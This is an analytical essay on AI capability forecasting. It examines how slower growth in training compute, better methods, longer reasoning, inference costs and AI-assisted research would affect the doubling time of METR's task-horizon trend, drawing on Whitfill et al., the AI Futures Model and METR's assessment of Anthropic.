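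If task length on METR's trend doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Suppose that a developer trains on the longest tasks its models can manage, and that the tokens per attempt grow in proportion to task length. After a year, each attempt uses eight times as much compute, while the compute available for training under the ceiling has grown only fourfold, enough for half as many attempts. The number of attempts would hold steady only if task length doubled every six months. To sustain a faster pace, the developer would have to get more learning from each attempt or find a way to train on shorter tasks.

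Long attempts also take up calendar time. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* found economic reasons for developers to keep runs under about nine months. Fitting 8,000 successive rounds into nine months leaves 49 minutes for each. If an attempt takes four hours, there is time for only about 1,600 rounds. Nesov also pointed out, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, that slow attempts reduce the number of training steps that fit into a few months. ScaleRL saves time by overlapping the work: some chips generate attempts while others update the weights, and the updates can run up to eight steps ahead.

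A model should learn less from each FLOP if it has to work for days before anyone can mark the result. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (2026), Patel offered a prize for explaining why progress nonetheless seemed to have stayed fast and was perhaps speeding up.

In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke suggested that developers may be getting far more out of the same number of FLOP. He thought that the efficiency of complex software depends more on avoiding serious mistakes than on brilliant ideas, and retold a story that an early GPT-4 run had summed many small numbers at too low a precision. ScaleRL offers some support, since a similar change in precision raised one version's asymptote by nine points. But developers can fix each mistake only once, and outsiders cannot tell how many remain.

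Goedecke also argued that people judge a model's intelligence badly once it is close to their own, so progress might have slowed without anyone noticing. That could explain mistaken impressions of new models, but not a rise in METR's measurements, which are based on completed tasks. A third suggestion, that models may have become more persistent or more familiar with their tools, fits those measurements better. Such traits can let models finish much longer tasks without much more compute.

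Another answer to Patel's question, *Why is AI still scaling?*, gave most of the credit to pre-training. In this view, pre-training sets the limit on what a model can do, and reinforcement learning brings the model up to it. Scout's higher asymptote is consistent with that, although Khatri and colleagues also raised the limit by changing only the recipe.

Developers may also be able to avoid much of the computation that long attempts require. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* showed that small improvements in accuracy on single steps can compound into much longer tasks. If a model makes a fatal error on 1% of steps, and errors are independent, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. Halving the error rate doubles that length to 138 steps. Training on short tasks that need little compute could therefore lengthen the tasks a model can complete, provided that the skills carry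 over and the model can plan the longer task. But if the error rate under a training recipe levelled off at one step in a thousand, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time would stop growing at about 690 steps, however much more compute the developer used.

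## How would slower compute growth change the doubling time?

The doubling time of task length depends on a succession of models, each with more compute and better methods than the last. A training curve shows only what one recipe gains from more compute, so predicting the doubling time takes a theory of how compute and methods grow together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) proposes a simple theory. In it, halving the growth rate of the compute that developers use for training and research also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so the doubling time becomes twice as long.

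### From compute growth to horizon growth

The theory starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a number for the quality of the methods. Call training compute $C$ and the algorithmic multiplier $M$. If $M$ rises from 1 to 3, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP gives the capability that used to take $3 \times 10^{25}$. The time horizon $Y$ depends only on the product:

$$Y = F(M \times C)$$

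It is easiest to count growth in doublings per year. If methods double in quality once a year and training compute doubles twice, effective compute doubles three times. Writing $g$ for each of these growth rates,

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_M + g_C)$$

where $\gamma$ is the number of times the horizon doubles for each doubling of effective compute.

Better methods come from experiments, so $M$ depends on experimental compute, $E$. Whitfill and colleagues borrowed a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

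$$\frac{dM}{dt} = k\,M^{1-\phi}\,E^{\lambda}$$

Here $k$ is a constant, $\lambda$ sets how much more research a developer gets from more experimental compute, and $\phi$ sets how much harder it becomes to improve methods that are already good. Dividing both sides by $M$ gives the growth rate of the multiplier, which is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/M^{\phi}$. If the top of that fraction grows faster than the bottom, methods improve faster and faster, which makes the bottom grow faster too, until the two keep pace. At that point $\lambda g_E = \phi g_M$, so

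$$g_M = \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\,g_E$$

In this account, algorithmic progress is steady only because experimental compute keeps growing. If developers stopped adding chips, they would still find improvements, but each would take longer than the last.

Now suppose that developers divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, so that both grow at the rate of the total, $g_{\text{total}}$. Putting the pieces together gives

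$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\right) g_{\text{total}}$$

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and total compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so the factor between those rates must also have been constant. This is possible only if $F$ is a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same amount. If $F$ remains a power law, the same factor will apply in the future.

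For example, if compute grows fourfold a year, or two doublings, and the horizon doubles every seven months, or 1.71 times a year, the factor is $1.71/2$, or 0.86 horizon doublings per compute doubling. If compute growth then falls to twofold a year, with the same factor the horizon doubles 0.86 times a year, or once every 14 months.

### A test on Llama and Qwen

The historical record can't test this proportionality, because compute grew at about the same rate throughout. Any other quantity that grew exponentially over those years, such as the number of AI researchers, would also look proportional to the horizon.

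Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested one consequence of the theory. Among models made with the same methods, a plot of the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should be a straight line with the same slope for every model family. They used two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose developers trained models of several sizes in nearly the same way. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

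A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. It explained 90.6% of the variation left after each combination of model family and benchmark got its own starting level (an $R^2$ of 0.906). But the points levelled off at the highest compute. One possible reason is that Meta trained its largest Llama model on the same text as its smallest, so the large one had too little text for its size. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced actual compute with an estimate of the least compute that could have produced an equally good model with the best balance of size and text. This raised the $R^2$ to 0.949.

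The fitted slope, $\gamma$, is about 0.45. With methods held fixed, ten times as much training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute. An earlier estimate of $\lambda/\phi$ for OpenAI is about 0.95. Together the two numbers imply 0.89 horizon doublings per compute doubling, so fourfold annual compute growth would produce a doubling time of 6.8 months, close to the seven METR measured.

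Some of that closeness is probably luck. When Whitfill and colleagues used the slope to estimate how fast methods had been improving, they got 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. They did not consider the test decisive, since it covered only two model families and other theories could predict the same straight line. Neither family consists of reasoning models, so the slope measures the return to pre-training and could be quite different for reasoning training.

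On the same numbers, growth in training compute accounts for about half of horizon growth, and better methods for the other half. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, compute's contribution would slow at once, raising the doubling time from 7 months to 9.4. Methods would slow more gradually. If $\lambda$ is 1, the doubling time would reach 12 months after a year and 13 after two, and eventually approach 14. Whitfill and colleagues left out this gradual adjustment because they expected it to take only months. They also left out the delay between buying chips and releasing a model trained on them. Both omissions make the slowdown arrive earlier in their forecasts.

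### What OpenAI's plans imply

For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's compute for research and training from 2018 to 2025, using the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years, they used OpenAI's spending projection to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute each dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly.

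If the old compute trend continued, AI would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2029. With OpenAI's projected compute, it would get there in 2033. The delay is about two years for a one-week horizon and seven years for a one-month horizon at 80% reliability.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings they need fall after the slowdown. Suppose the doubling time goes from 7 months to 14 at the start of 2028. A milestone one doubling away on that date arrives 7 months late, and one that is five doublings away arrives 35 months late. Since 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, reaching the same task length at 80% takes two or more extra doublings, all at the slow pace.

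OpenAI has since raised its planned computing spending through 2030 from about $600 billion earlier in the year to about $750 billion, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's planned cloud spending hits $750 billion as computing efforts ramp up* (2026). In this model, the delay depends only on the growth rate, so a larger total doesn't necessarily shorten it. If OpenAI spent 25% more in every year than it had planned, the slowdown after 2028 would be just as sharp. Spending the extra money mainly in 2029 and 2030 would make the slowdown milder.

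Compute growth could also slow because of construction times rather than budgets. The best guess in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware, a total that was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that until around 2035. The same growth would then take roughly twice as long, so its average rate would be about half as high.

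### Researchers as well as chips

In the basic model, only experimental compute improves methods. This leaves out the people who design the experiments, whose number need not grow more slowly when compute growth slows. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let research depend on both, giving staff a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute 0.33, and assumed that OpenAI's staff would continue to grow 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

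The table applies those weights to several rates of compute growth, starting in each case from a seven-month doubling time at fourfold growth.

| Compute growth per year | Doubling time if only compute matters | Doubling time if staff also grow 1.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 7 months | 7 months |
| 3 times | 8.8 months | 8.5 months |
| 2.5 times | 10.6 months | 9.9 months |
| 2 times | 14 months | 12 months |
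| 1.5 times | 24 months | 18 months |

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, which puts it in the top row. OpenAI's threefold growth puts it in the second. At those rates the model predicts very little slowing. Staff make a large difference only when compute growth is already low, and they matter less if compute deserves more weight than Whitfill and colleagues gave it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, puts labour's share at 12% to 35%. At 20%, halving compute growth from fourfold to twofold reduces horizon growth by 48%, nearly as much as the cut in compute growth.

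The assumption of a power law is harder to defend, because the Llama and Qwen results still bent slightly downwards after the correction. Fitting a curve with diminishing returns raised the $R^2$ from 0.949 to 0.972. When Whitfill and colleagues used that curve for the forecast, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Their main forecast therefore understates the delay from a slowdown if returns to compute diminish, and overstates it if returns increase. However, the bend is small and based on 30 points from two model families, so it is weak evidence for a five-year difference.

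### If AI does the research

The model also assumes there is no self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems improve their own software without more chips. If AI systems do a growing share of the research, the effective number of researchers depends on how capable those systems are and can rise much faster than 1.6-fold a year.

How far this could go with a fixed stock of chips depends on how well labour can replace compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a formula with a single number, $\rho$, for how easily one can stand in for the other:

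$$\text{speed of progress} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here labour $L$ and compute $K$ both start at 1 and have equal weights. When $\rho$ is negative and compute stays at 1, $L^{\rho}$ approaches zero as labour grows without limit, so speed cannot exceed $(1/2)^{1/\rho}$. This maximum is 32 times today's speed for $\rho = -0.2$, but only twice today's speed for $\rho = -1$. Proportionality is a good approximation if the true value of $\rho$ is nearer to $-1$. At $\rho = -0.2$, software progress could speed up a great deal before the supply of chips held it back.

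In some models of AI progress, the pace depends on the amount of compute instead of its growth. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the speed of capability progress equals the research productivity of current AI models times the square root of research compute, so quadrupling that compute doubles the pace. If compute stopped growing, progress would continue at its current pace and then accelerate as better AI models made research more productive. Under Whitfill and colleagues' theory, progress would instead slow down year after year.

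The difference comes mostly from $\phi$, which makes each improvement harder to find than the last. *Agreements Have a Clock* has no such penalty and gives better models an increasing advantage in research, so its capability index takes about 15 months to cover its first half and 3 months to cover the second. These figures don't translate directly into a doubling time, because the index has no fixed conversion into task length. But they show that forecasts of the effects of a chip shortage depend heavily on whether new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

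The LessWrong post *How slower does takeoff go with 10× less compute* takes an intermediate position. It considers a sudden cut in compute after which hardware stays constant, so all further growth has to come from software. Software efficiency now improves perhaps tenfold a year. That rate would fall with less compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, but probably by a smaller factor than the cut. A tenfold cut might therefore slow software progress only several-fold, though capability would also stop gaining from hardware growth.

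### The speed-up that total compute cannot explain

The proportionality model has trouble explaining the recent past. The only clear change in horizon growth since 2019 was a speed-up in 2024, and total compute did not start growing faster at the same time. With the factor of 0.86 from the worked example, compute would need to grow about 11-fold a year to produce a four-month doubling time, or 16-fold for 3.5 months. OpenAI's data-centre power, a rough guide to its computing capacity, grew only about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

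The equation can still hold if the speed-up came from $M$, the quality of methods. At a slope of 0.45, a four-month doubling time would require methods to improve about 25-fold a year, instead of the 3.5-fold that Whitfill and colleagues estimated for the whole period. That rate isn't absurd for a short time. Epoch AI estimated that the first reasoning models' gain was equivalent to using roughly ten times more pre-training compute, which at the same slope gives about 1.5 doublings of the horizon. Two years of four-month doublings contain 2.6 more doublings than two years at the old pace. The introduction of reasoning could therefore account for more than half of the extra doublings, leaving about one for the later expansion of reasoning training and everything else.

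But in the theory, algorithmic progress follows smoothly from the growth of experimental compute. It doesn't include sudden discoveries or a new stage of training that starts small and expands a thousandfold in a year. It can therefore describe the effect of a general slowdown in compute growth, but not when a temporary boost from reasoning training would end.

### A fast phase followed by the old pace

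The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, which predicted a return to the seven-month pace in 2027, treats the speed-up as just such a temporary boost. Let the fast phase last $T$ months with a doubling time of $d_1$, and let the old doubling time be $d_0$. When the phase ends, the horizon is longer than the old trend would have made it by a factor of

$$2^{\,T/d_1 - T/d_0}$$

If AI task length doubles every 3.5 months instead of every 7 for two years, it gains $24/3.5 - 24/7$, or about 3.4, extra doublings, which is a factor of 11. If the doubling time then returns to 7 months, the trend stays two years ahead of the old one.

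The end of the catch-up and a slowdown in total compute would therefore have different effects, and one could follow the other. The table compares these effects for a hypothetical model series with a horizon of 5 minutes at the start of 2024. The last column gives the date when the series reaches a horizon of one working month (167 hours).

| Doubling time in 2024 and 2025 | Doubling time from 2026 | Horizon at the start of 2026 | One-month horizon |
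|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 months | 54 minutes | May 2030 |
| 3.5 months | 3.5 months | 9.7 hours | March 2027 |
| 3.5 months | 7 months | 9.7 hours | May 2028 |
| 3.5 months | 14 months | 9.7 hours | October 2030 |
| 7 months | 14 months | 54 minutes | October 2034 |

Returning to the old pace delays this series by 14 months compared with continued fast growth. Halving the growth of total compute as well delays it by another 29 months. The early gain also saves more time if compute growth slows later. It brings the one-month horizon forward by two years when doublings take seven months and by four years when they take 14 months, because each doubling it replaces would have taken longer.

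A sharp return to seven months is a simplification, because reasoning training will keep growing with the rest of the budget. Suppose growth in total compute still supplies the 1.71 doublings a year of the old seven-month pace, and reasoning training, growing by 3.0 orders of magnitude a year, supplied the other 1.29 doublings of the four-month pace. Each tenfold increase in reasoning training then added 0.43 doublings. At the compute ceiling, reasoning training grows by only 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and adds 0.26 doublings, so the doubling time settles at about six months. If total compute growth then fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the doubling time would become 12 months.

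These figures attribute the whole speed-up to reasoning training and assume that every tenfold increase in training compute brings the same gain. If longer reasoning or better methods caused part of the speed-up, the end of the catch-up would slow progress less than these figures suggest. But if training recipes were already close to the best performance they can reach, further reasoning training would add almost nothing, and the doubling time would rise back to seven months or more.

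### Horizons without written reasoning

*Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, measured how fast the horizon grows when models answer without writing out any reasoning. The horizon doubled about every 373 days, and each doubling was associated with about 3.1 times more pre-training compute.

Without written reasoning, task length doubles once a year, which is a third as fast as the four-month pace and much slower than the seven-month pace. Written reasoning has therefore contributed a large part of recent growth in task length. This fits the view that the speed-up depended on reasoning training, but the comparison can't separate the effect of that training from that of the extra inference compute that written reasoning uses, because removing the writing removes both.

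If each doubling of task length takes 3.1 times as much pre-training compute, a 12-month doubling time is consistent with compute growing about threefold a year. If compute grew only twofold a year, the same relationship would lengthen the doubling time to almost 20 months. The 3.1 is lower than the 4.6 implied by the Llama and Qwen slope, as expected if newer models in the comparison also had better methods, so that less of each doubling came from added compute.

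The 373-day figure is not a forecast of the doubling time after reasoning training stops growing quickly. A reasoning model keeps the skills it has learned, and better pre-training can make its written steps more reliable. Small gains in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible, so a year's progress in pre-training may well lengthen a reasoning model's horizon more than that of a model that answers immediately.

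### How the AI Futures Model handles a slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to combine compute, research and automation in one forecast. The group, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*, used it to predict when a company will have an Automated Coder, an AI that can take over all of the company's coding work. The model starts with METR's trend and adjusts it for slower growth in compute and staff, which slows the trend, and for automated research, which speeds it up. The forecasters also thought each doubling of the horizon would probably take less effective compute than the one before, since an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

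As in Whitfill and colleagues' equations, compute affects the forecast through both the size of training runs and the experiments that improve the software. The group now projects slower growth in compute and staff than in its earlier model, which moves its forecast for full automation of coding about a year later. It also counts experimental compute as an input to research, where the earlier model counted only labour, and this adds about another year. Together, these changes account for about two of the five years by which the central forecast moved.

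Other assumptions matter far more than compute growth. In a note for METR, Kwa pointed out that changing a single parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes, can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle that parameter, so the note's simpler model leaves them out and has eight parameters instead of 33. In that model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then twofold in 2030, slowing to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Software efficiency initially improves fivefold a year, so compute directly supplies only about 37% of the initial growth in effective compute.

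In that model, AI reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032 in the median case, before most of the projected slowdown in compute has happened. AI labour also makes up for some of the lost growth, but only some. If the share of research tasks that AI can do rises from 50% to 90%, the share left to people falls from 50% to 10%, so each remaining task gets five times as much labour. With an exponent of 0.2 on labour, which is within the note's range, research output rises by only 40%. Compute has most of the weight across that range, so a shortage of chips would still slow research considerably.

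The AI Futures Project considered the reasoning catch-up separately. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, called the scale-up of reinforcement learning since 2024 a "very plausible" explanation for the recent speed-up. On that view, growth should return towards the long-run average "starting about now". If the horizon grew exponentially, Kokotajlo's version of the model predicted an Automated Coder in 2034 with a present doubling time of about 5.5 months, and in 2030 with a doubling time of four months.

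Three months later, the forecasters moved towards the faster rate. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened the estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and co-author Eli Lifland shortened it to 4.5. They cited METR's revised tasks and new models that had stayed on the fast trend. Together with other changes, this moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters had previously assumed that the catch-up would end soon, but they now used the measured current pace. The doubling time in their model can still change in later years.

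By the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group relied less on time horizons and gave most weight to coding uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes a company's software engineers. It also began to simulate the leading model's training run. In the simulation, improved software now helps only after a developer has trained a new model with it, which slows the fastest scenarios and makes it possible to estimate the effect of deliberately reducing compute. But the group's estimate of when compute growth will slow is older than its estimate of how fast AI is improving, because it had not updated its compute projections since December 2025. One of the forecasters had become more optimistic about investment since then.

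## What else could keep the doubling fast when compute growth slows?

Growth in training compute directly accounts for only about half of the growth in task length, according to the estimate from the Llama and Qwen models. If compute growth slows, developers could make up some of the loss by improving their methods, letting models reason longer when answering, or having AI systems do more of the research. All three use chips, so a chip shortage would make them less effective too.

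### Better methods

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. Researchers measure how much models have improved, subtract the part they attribute to extra training compute, and credit the rest to better methods and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this using the statistical approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They placed 179 models on one capability scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. For models made with the same recipe, they assumed that

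$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $C$ is capability and $F$ is training compute. The number $k$ sets how much capability a given proportional increase in compute adds, and $b$ is the quality of the methods.

Ho and colleagues estimated $k$ by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ then rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

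$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

To produce the other 0.25 units, training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year, which is the rate Epoch AI had measured for large training runs. The agreement is encouraging, but the sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mainly because estimates of $k$ differed across the three Llama generations.

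The uncertainty matters less for the doubling time. Ho and colleagues compared their scale with METR's results and found that one more unit of capability corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long. Based on that relationship, the last column of the table shows how fast the horizon would double if methods kept improving at the estimated rate and training compute stayed fixed.

| Llama generation used for $k$ | $k$ | Yearly fall in compute needed | Capability gain from methods, units a year | Doubling time from methods alone |
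|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times (2–10) | 0.30 | 7.5 months |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times (1–10) | 0.26 | 8.7 months |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times (7–50) | 0.40 | 5.6 months |

The efficiency estimates differ by a factor of five, but the longest doubling time is only about one and a half times the shortest. With a low $k$, compute adds little capability, so a modest improvement in methods equals a huge amount of compute. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figures, but had no strong reason to leave them out. Their full range for the gain from methods, 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, corresponds to doubling times from 22 months down to 4.5 months.

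Other estimates of how fast methods improve fall both below and above sixfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold, Kwa's simple model for METR starts at fivefold, and the LessWrong post on a tenfold cut in compute assumes about tenfold. If methods improve sixfold a year while compute grows fourfold, methods account for 56% of the growth in effective compute. Kaplan's statement that algorithms had dominated recent progress suggests a somewhat higher share at Anthropic.

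It is less clear whether this progress would continue if compute growth slowed. At the average $k$, fourfold annual growth in compute and the measured gain from methods give a doubling time of 4.3 months. If compute growth fell to twofold and methods kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would rise only to 5.5 months. If methods also slowed in proportion to experimental compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' theory, it would eventually rise to 8.5 months. All the historical estimates come from years when experimental compute was growing quickly, so they can't show which assumption is right.

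The sixfold figure may also include gains that developers can't repeat. Because $F$ includes only training compute, the calculation counts any improvement from longer thinking as algorithmic progress, so the change from ordinary models to reasoning models would appear as a burst of such progress. Efficiency could also improve faster at $10^{25}$ FLOP than at $10^{21}$, because some methods may help more at large scale. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this and assumed the rate was the same at every scale.

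### Why a new advance need not bend the trend

Reasoning training was a large advance, but progress need not slow once developers have finished scaling it up if another advance takes its place. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that steady trends in AI are the sum of many advances, several of which looked like breakthroughs to people inside the companies. The trend already includes these advances, as it does better training environments, so a promising new method is no reason to expect faster progress than before.

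Greenblatt thought that perhaps two advances in the past 20 years had clearly broken the trend: deep learning at a substantial scale and, less certainly, large-scale generative pre-training. In 2025 Greenblatt thought that reasoning models had probably raised progress only somewhat above trend. Epoch AI later found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others, so that judgement now looks too cautious.

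The argument also depends on growing effort. Greenblatt thought companies could keep finding advances because they were putting exponentially more effort into the search. That effort includes compute for experiments, so slower compute growth could also slow the discovery of new advances.

Some ways of improving models depend more on money and labour than on chips. Greenblatt calculated that $1 billion, which might be a twentieth of a large developer's annual spending, would buy a million reinforcement learning environments at $1,000 each. Companies also tend to make mistakes in their largest training runs, because they get only one or a few attempts at each new scale, and they could correct these mistakes. Greenblatt expected this to continue for a while after compute stopped growing, but doubted that it would add much. Even a fourfold gain in effective compute would equal only about half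 a year of progress.

### Thinking for longer

Most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement over the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from longer reasoning. Ord measured the share on three tests in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
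| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI had attributed only about half of the gain to longer thinking. It compared the older model with the newer one with extended thinking off, but even then the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one. Ord corrected for that difference. Ord's result is still based on one pair of models, and on the last test it depends on extending a straight line close to a score of zero, where the trend can't stay straight.

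Developers can't extend METR's trend just by giving existing models more time. METR wants to measure the best each model can do, so it already lets the model use so many tokens that more would barely improve the results. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* calls a model saturated when a 10% increase in cost lengthens its time horizon by only 1%. If that rate held, spending 30 times as much would lengthen the horizon by 40%, or half a doubling. At one doubling every four months, that is two months of progress.

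### What long tasks cost to run

Longer tasks also take more tokens, so even if the trend continued, running the models could become too expensive for it to matter in practice. In December 2025 Ord used a METR chart of time horizon against spending per task to estimate an "hourly" cost, which is the spending limit needed to reach a given horizon divided by the length of that horizon in human working time. On this measure, a software engineer costs $120 an hour.

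At their most economical task lengths, the models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3. They cost much more near their limits: GPT-5 went from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that unsustainable spending on inference was partly driving METR's trend, and that practical use would fall increasingly behind the trend.

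The chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from the price of o1, which was unusually expensive. More fundamentally, the calculation overstates the cost of a typical two-hour task because it divides a model's whole spending allowance by two hours. To reach its full two-hour horizon, a model needs an allowance large enough to finish some tasks much longer than two hours, because successes on those tasks help raise the fitted curve.

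METR's records of token use allow a more direct estimate, which suggests that rising cost per hour of human work explains little of METR's trend. At public prices, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. For recent leading models, successful runs on tasks near their horizon cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and this percentage has not risen as horizons have grown. Models may succeed more often on cheaper tasks, so 3% is probably too low for a typical task, but this bias would distort the trend in that percentage only if it had changed over time. When only successes that cost less than 1/32 of what a person would charge are counted, the doubling time since 2024 is still about three months.

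The cost of reaching a given level of capability also falls quickly. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI put the general trend very roughly at 5 to 10 times a year. At 10 times a year, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

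Some of this saving comes from better chips and more efficient software, and some from smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Epoch AI warned that these smaller models do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so the measured fall may be faster than the real one. Models below a certain size probably also can't be capable general agents, however well developers train them.

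Falling costs make existing abilities cheaper and free up chips for other work, but they do not create new abilities. If task length grows eightfold in a year and token use grows in proportion, doing the same number of tasks at the new length takes eight times as many tokens. A 5- to 10-fold yearly drop in cost would roughly offset that if it applied fully to the newest models, but it does not. More chips or fewer long tasks would have to make up the difference.

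### AI systems that speed up research

AI could offset a chip shortage for longer by finding better methods faster than people do. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data and interview about 15 employees over eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

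METR based its main calculation on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. If task length followed the index, a 1.9-fold speedup would shorten a four-month doubling time to about two months.

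METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI still could not make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*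 (Mowshowitz, 2026). This matters because a shortage of compute is one of the most likely bottlenecks.

METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies, but it depends on them for access. It acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access in future. Anthropic's interests are harder to determine. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for slower progress. Evidence of rapid acceleration could help both the share sale and the case for slowing down.

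### A faster pace or a single jump?

The simplest alternative explanation is that Anthropic released one unusually good model. Its Mythos models are larger than its Opus models and scored far higher, which would steepen a line through the scores even if progress before and after Mythos had continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz thought this was a defensible reading of the released models alone. But it doesn't fit METR's data on unreleased models, because those models kept improving faster than the old rate after the jump.

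A jump combined with a faster pace is harder to rule out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fit the data quite well. Starting the faster phase ten weeks later raised the figure to 1.69. Dprkay guessed that progress had been about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice the old rate.

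The small number of models limits what we can conclude from the shape of the trend line. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how well their method detects acceleration. It usually found a doubling in the rate within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. METR had a full year of data and a confidence interval that excludes an unchanged rate, so its result is more reliable than a typical detection of that kind. But it is still an estimate from a few models, and the best of them have nearly mastered the benchmarks used to score them.

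The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. Including models from all developers reduces METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Nostalgebraist attributes Anthropic's faster progress to its starting large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI, which would also produce this difference. If so, part of the acceleration is a delayed version of the reasoning catch-up and should end when Anthropic reaches its own compute ceiling.

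METR saw Anthropic's internal data and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, which is evidence against late reinforcement learning as the main cause. But Dprkay pointed out that, of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted, one favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted, and two mentioned hiring.

### How much faster would researchers have to be?

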